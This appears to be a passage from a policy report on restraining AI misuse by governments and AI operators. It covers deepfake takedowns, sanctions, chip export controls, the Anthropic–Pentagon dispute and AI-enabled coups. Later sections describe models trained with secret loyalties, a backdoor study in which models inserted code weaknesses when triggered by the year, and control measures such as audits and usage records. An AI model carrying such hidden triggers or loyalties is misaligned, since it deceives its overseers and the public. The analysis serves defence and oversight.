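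An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty can make a platform much more likely to remove such images. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-made nude pictures of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy against nudity without consent. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in more than three weeks. US copyright law can make a platform liable if it ignores a complaint, whereas X faced no such penalty for ignoring its own policy. This was a small test on one platform, but the difference is too large to be chance.

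Civil liberties groups object that people will use the Act to remove lawful pictures, such as news photographs or consensual pornography. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an illegal image up but not if it removes a legal one in good faith, and the person who posted the picture has no right to appeal under the Act. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding a right to appeal and a penalty for knowingly false complaints, while keeping the deadline.

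Even prompt removal may come too late, because a picture can circulate around a school in an afternoon. A platform that has to look for identical copies may miss one that somebody has cropped, and private messages are harder for it to check than public posts. It therefore also helps to act earlier, against services made to produce these pictures. App stores, advertising networks and payment firms can refuse "nudify" apps like DeepNude with little effect on anyone else.

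Sites that specialise in deepfakes depend on outside companies too. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after an important service provider withdrew, and its operators said they would not reopen it. Some of its users presumably moved elsewhere, and people who had downloaded the videos kept them. But users lost a large, easily found place to share new videos and pay others to make them.

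## What works when the misuser is a government or the AI's own operator?

Banks, AI providers and DNA suppliers can turn a criminal away because the criminal depends on them and the law supports them. But a government can build or commandeer a model, has little to fear from its own prosecutors, and issues the passports that identity checks rely on. The leaders of an AI company have similar power over its safeguards, because the people who run the classifiers and read the records work for them.

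The restraints that can still work on a government or operator misusing AI depend on whom it needs. A state that hacks foreign companies may want good relations with the countries it attacks. A state that monitors its own people may rely on private suppliers. A president or chief executive who wants to seize power needs other people to go along with it, at least for now.

### States that attack from abroad

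After a foreign hacking campaign, investigators try to identify who was responsible, as they would after a suspicious outbreak. Governments can then name the culprit, charge individual hackers or impose sanctions, such as freezing assets. In the formula pB > c + qS, this attribution raises q, the chance of getting caught, while charges and sanctions make up S, the penalty.

The most encouraging case involves China. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015, under threat of sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for its government. It counted about 60 break-ins a month by these groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 a month by May 2016.

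The decline began in mid-2014, so the agreement can't have caused all of it. The charges may have helped, but Xi was also reorganising the army at the time. The improvement didn't last, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Russia and North Korea seem to have changed even less. In April 2021 the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for a large espionage campaign, expelled ten diplomats and imposed sanctions. By the end of 2023 the same service's hackers were reading Microsoft executives' email, and the Russian group in Anthropic's report appears to be the same team. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over thefts and attacks, but in February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Sanctions may even give North Korea more reason to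 steal, since a country cut off from normal trade has more use for stolen money.

Penalties probably worked better on China because it had more trade to lose. They can also affect individuals. Belgian police arrested a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. But a hacker who never leaves their home country faces little risk of arrest.

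Attribution is useful even if it deters nobody. Once investigators publish a group's methods, other targets can look for them, and the group has to build new tools. AI makes having to build new tools less of a setback, because the Russian group's agents could rebuild malware automatically.

Export controls on advanced chips limit what a state can do, whatever its intentions. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The department closed that gap in October 2023, but smuggling continued. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. In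 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American models, so the controls have not kept capable AI away from the Chinese state. They may still have slowed China's AI development. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip restrictions, not money. But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

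Controls are even less likely to prevent a state from using a model it already has. Suppose a ministry wants AI to read 50 short messages a day from each of 100 million people. At 50 tokens per message, that is 250 billion tokens a day. If one chip can read 5,000 tokens per second, the ministry needs about 580 chips, far fewer than the lowest estimate of the number smuggled in a single year.

### A supplier that withdraws its service

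Foreign pressure has also done little for people whose own government is watching them. In October 2019 the United States put eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision, on an export blacklist over the repression of the Uyghurs. Hikvision is still in business, and there is little sign that the blacklist reduced the surveillance. A supplier may have more influence if the government depends on its product.

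In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this. The following month, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the article. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, while continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel.

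Microsoft examined its own financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the stored calls, because it promises its customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not access. The contract already contained the prohibition, but Microsoft acted on it only after people talked to journalists, and it might never have found out without them.

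By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. It appears to have taken them out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report, according to the *Guardian* article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit had to move an enormous archive and lost some AI tools, but a state can easily cope with that.

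### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a supplier insists on limits in advance. The department has used special versions of Claude since March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person making the decision.

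In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency that bought location records on millions of people used to lack the staff to study them all, but AI could do it.

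On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

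OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms and argues that they give better protection than Anthropic's did.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, even with purchased data |
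| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| What the company can check | It cannot see the military's requests | It runs its own classifiers, and its cleared staff take part |
| What it can do about a violation | It cannot change or shut down a delivered model | It can end the contract |

Anthropic's limits were broader as written, but they depended entirely on the department keeping its word. OpenAI's are easier to enforce because its model runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, but their wording is looser. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and the clause on weapons refers partly to policy that the department writes. OpenAI says the contract is tied to current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. It also says cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous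 weapons, but a model in a data centre could presumably choose targets for a drone with a radio link.

OpenAI and the department added the ban on using purchased data in a March 2 revision, while the dispute with Anthropic was in the news. Anthropic's refusal may have helped bring this about, and so influenced the government even after it had changed suppliers.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the department also asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, so outsiders can't be sure which account is right. The public can't judge whether a contract's limits are real without knowing what the contract contains.

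### Overriding or replacing a supplier

A supplier's refusal may achieve very little if the government can buy from someone else. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in September that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other companies' models and that users liked the replacements (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had an obvious interest in saying users were happy, but nothing suggests that the military suffered badly from the change.

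Michael also called relying on one model a mistake and wants several suppliers from now on. Having several protects the military if one falls behind or fails. It also means the next company to refuse will have less influence, because a replacement will already be installed.

One reply is that refusal still hinders the government. The move took about half a year, and the argument became public, so legislators and voters learned what the department wanted. Refusal therefore matters more in a democracy than in a state where newspapers can't report the dispute. It also works better if every capable supplier refuses. OpenAI says that several leading laboratories share its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a government able to run a good open-weight model doesn't need any of those laboratories.

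The cost to the company can be much higher. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Other companies will notice that loss whatever the courts eventually decide.

So far the courts have disagreed. Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the department could choose its suppliers but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that just after the department formally declared the company a risk, an official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

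On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters reports that the majority took seriously the danger of an "overly constrained" model shutting down mid-operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a model after delivering it. But a model trained to refuse can do so without any action by the company, so her finding does not fully address the concern. Testing before use would address it better, and she noted that the department had not explained why its tests would be inadequate.

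Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

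### Whether companies may judge governments

Many people would object to Anthropic's limits even if they worked. Its unelected managers answer to investors, whereas a defence secretary answers to a president and Congress. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The company could one day refuse something the country badly needs, or use its position to influence policy.

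According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them for permission if it needed an exception. A strong objection to having a supplier approve operations one at a time is that a commander in the middle of a battle can't wait for a software company to answer the phone, and the company would be making military decisions.

The objection is much weaker against general limits that both sides know before they sign. A company that won't sell a product for some purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. If companies had no right to refuse, a government could make any of them take part in its abuses. Microsoft used the same right in its decision, which Smith describes as a company choosing what to offer its customers.

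It would still be better if legislatures set the most important limits. A law against AI-driven mass surveillance would apply to every supplier and to models the government built itself, so the government couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. Courts could enforce it, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. Suppliers' limits are most useful where the law does not yet cover a misuse, or where the legislature no longer restrains the government.

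### A small group that seizes power

Today, a president who wants to stay on illegally, or a chief executive who wants to rule, would need thousands of helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the state, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection. They mean future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the likeliest plotters, even in established democracies.

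Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, only five people could raise the alarm, and the chance that none does rises to about 77%. The exact numbers are unreliable because real people influence one another, but replacing most of the helpers removes most of the chances for someone to object.

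Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army or ministry could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to a model's training could make it serve them while it appears to serve everyone.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everybody else.

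A model that refuses to help with a coup would protect best against open loyalty to a leader. Its refusal would partly replace the refusals that soldiers and officials might have made. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so they protect much less than a thousand people would. A leader who controls the training can also remove the refusals. Removing them takes further training, which an honest employee might notice, so a company could require two separate teams to approve any change to the weights.

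Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make rules against misuse and enforce them. To enforce them, a project needs a record of who asked the model for what, including requests from the chief executive. The record has to go to someone the leaders can't dismiss or overrule, such as an independent board or a court. In the military's version of Claude, software scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't intervene. If nobody outside the chain of command reads the scores, they protect against misuse by subordinates but not by the people in charge.

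Secret loyalties are harder to deal with because the model behaves normally until something triggers them. Davidson and colleagues want projects to audit their systems for such loyalties. An auditor would need access to the weights and the training data, and might still miss one. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Auditors should therefore also examine the records of a model's training, where a hidden loyalty may be easier to find than in the model's answers.

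They recommend sharing leading systems with several groups to counter exclusive access. A legislature, the courts and rival companies could then use equally good AI to examine what a government or a laboratory is doing. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which resembles Michael's plan for the Pentagon. Whether using several suppliers prevents abuse depends on how the government combines their systems. Suppose each of three suppliers' models has an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order. If any one of them can carry out the order alone, the chance that it goes ahead is 87.5%. If the order needs all three to comply, the chance falls to 12.5%. An army that wants reliability will prefer the first arrangement, so legislators would have to require the second for the most dangerous decisions.

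No one has yet staged a coup of this kind, so these remedies are untested against one. They are also weak because the people they would restrain often have to agree to them. For example, a chief executive can cancel an audit, and a president can dismiss an inspector. It is best to adopt the remedies before anyone knows who will benefit, through a law or contract that takes several independent people to undo.

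### Powers that a bad government would inherit

Safeguards against misuse by citizens can make abuse by governments worse. Identity checks create a list of who uses the most capable models. Monitoring creates a record of what people ask, including their private worries and political plans. Tiered access can leave officials with abilities that journalists and opposition parties lack, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A well-meaning government may build these systems to catch fraud gangs, and a later one can use them against its opponents. Governments can also use controls for new purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export rules against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

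Monitoring can do more harm than good even if an abusive government is unlikely. Suppose a monitoring system prevents 100 units of harm a year, but there is a 2% chance each year that an abusive government takes over and uses the stored records to do 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 200 units a year, twice what the system prevents. If the provider deletes most records after a month, so that the new government inherits only a tenth of them, the expected harm falls to 20 units a year and the system is worth having.

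Societies should not give up controls on citizens. An abusive government can build its own surveillance in time, as Mali's intelligence service did with a consultant's help, so abandoning a safeguard does not remove the danger. A successful pathogen attack would kill people under any government, and might lead frightened voters to accept far more surveillance than the safeguard required.

When a government might misuse AI safeguards, it is better to choose ones that give it little extra power. Vaccines, stockpiles of masks and repaired software protect people without recording anything about them. DNA screening records who ordered dangerous sequences, but few people ever order any. Searching everyone's conversations for signs of violence gives a government far more power. The risk of misuse is a good reason to limit such searches to the gravest harms, keep the results only briefly and require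 a court order before officials can see them.

Shared access and tiered access can also coexist. Giving a restricted model to a parliament's auditors, a few universities and an independent court office would help them check the government without also giving the model to fraud gangs. The government should not have sole control of the vetting, because an official who decides which watchdogs may use the best tools can exclude those most likely to find wrongdoing.
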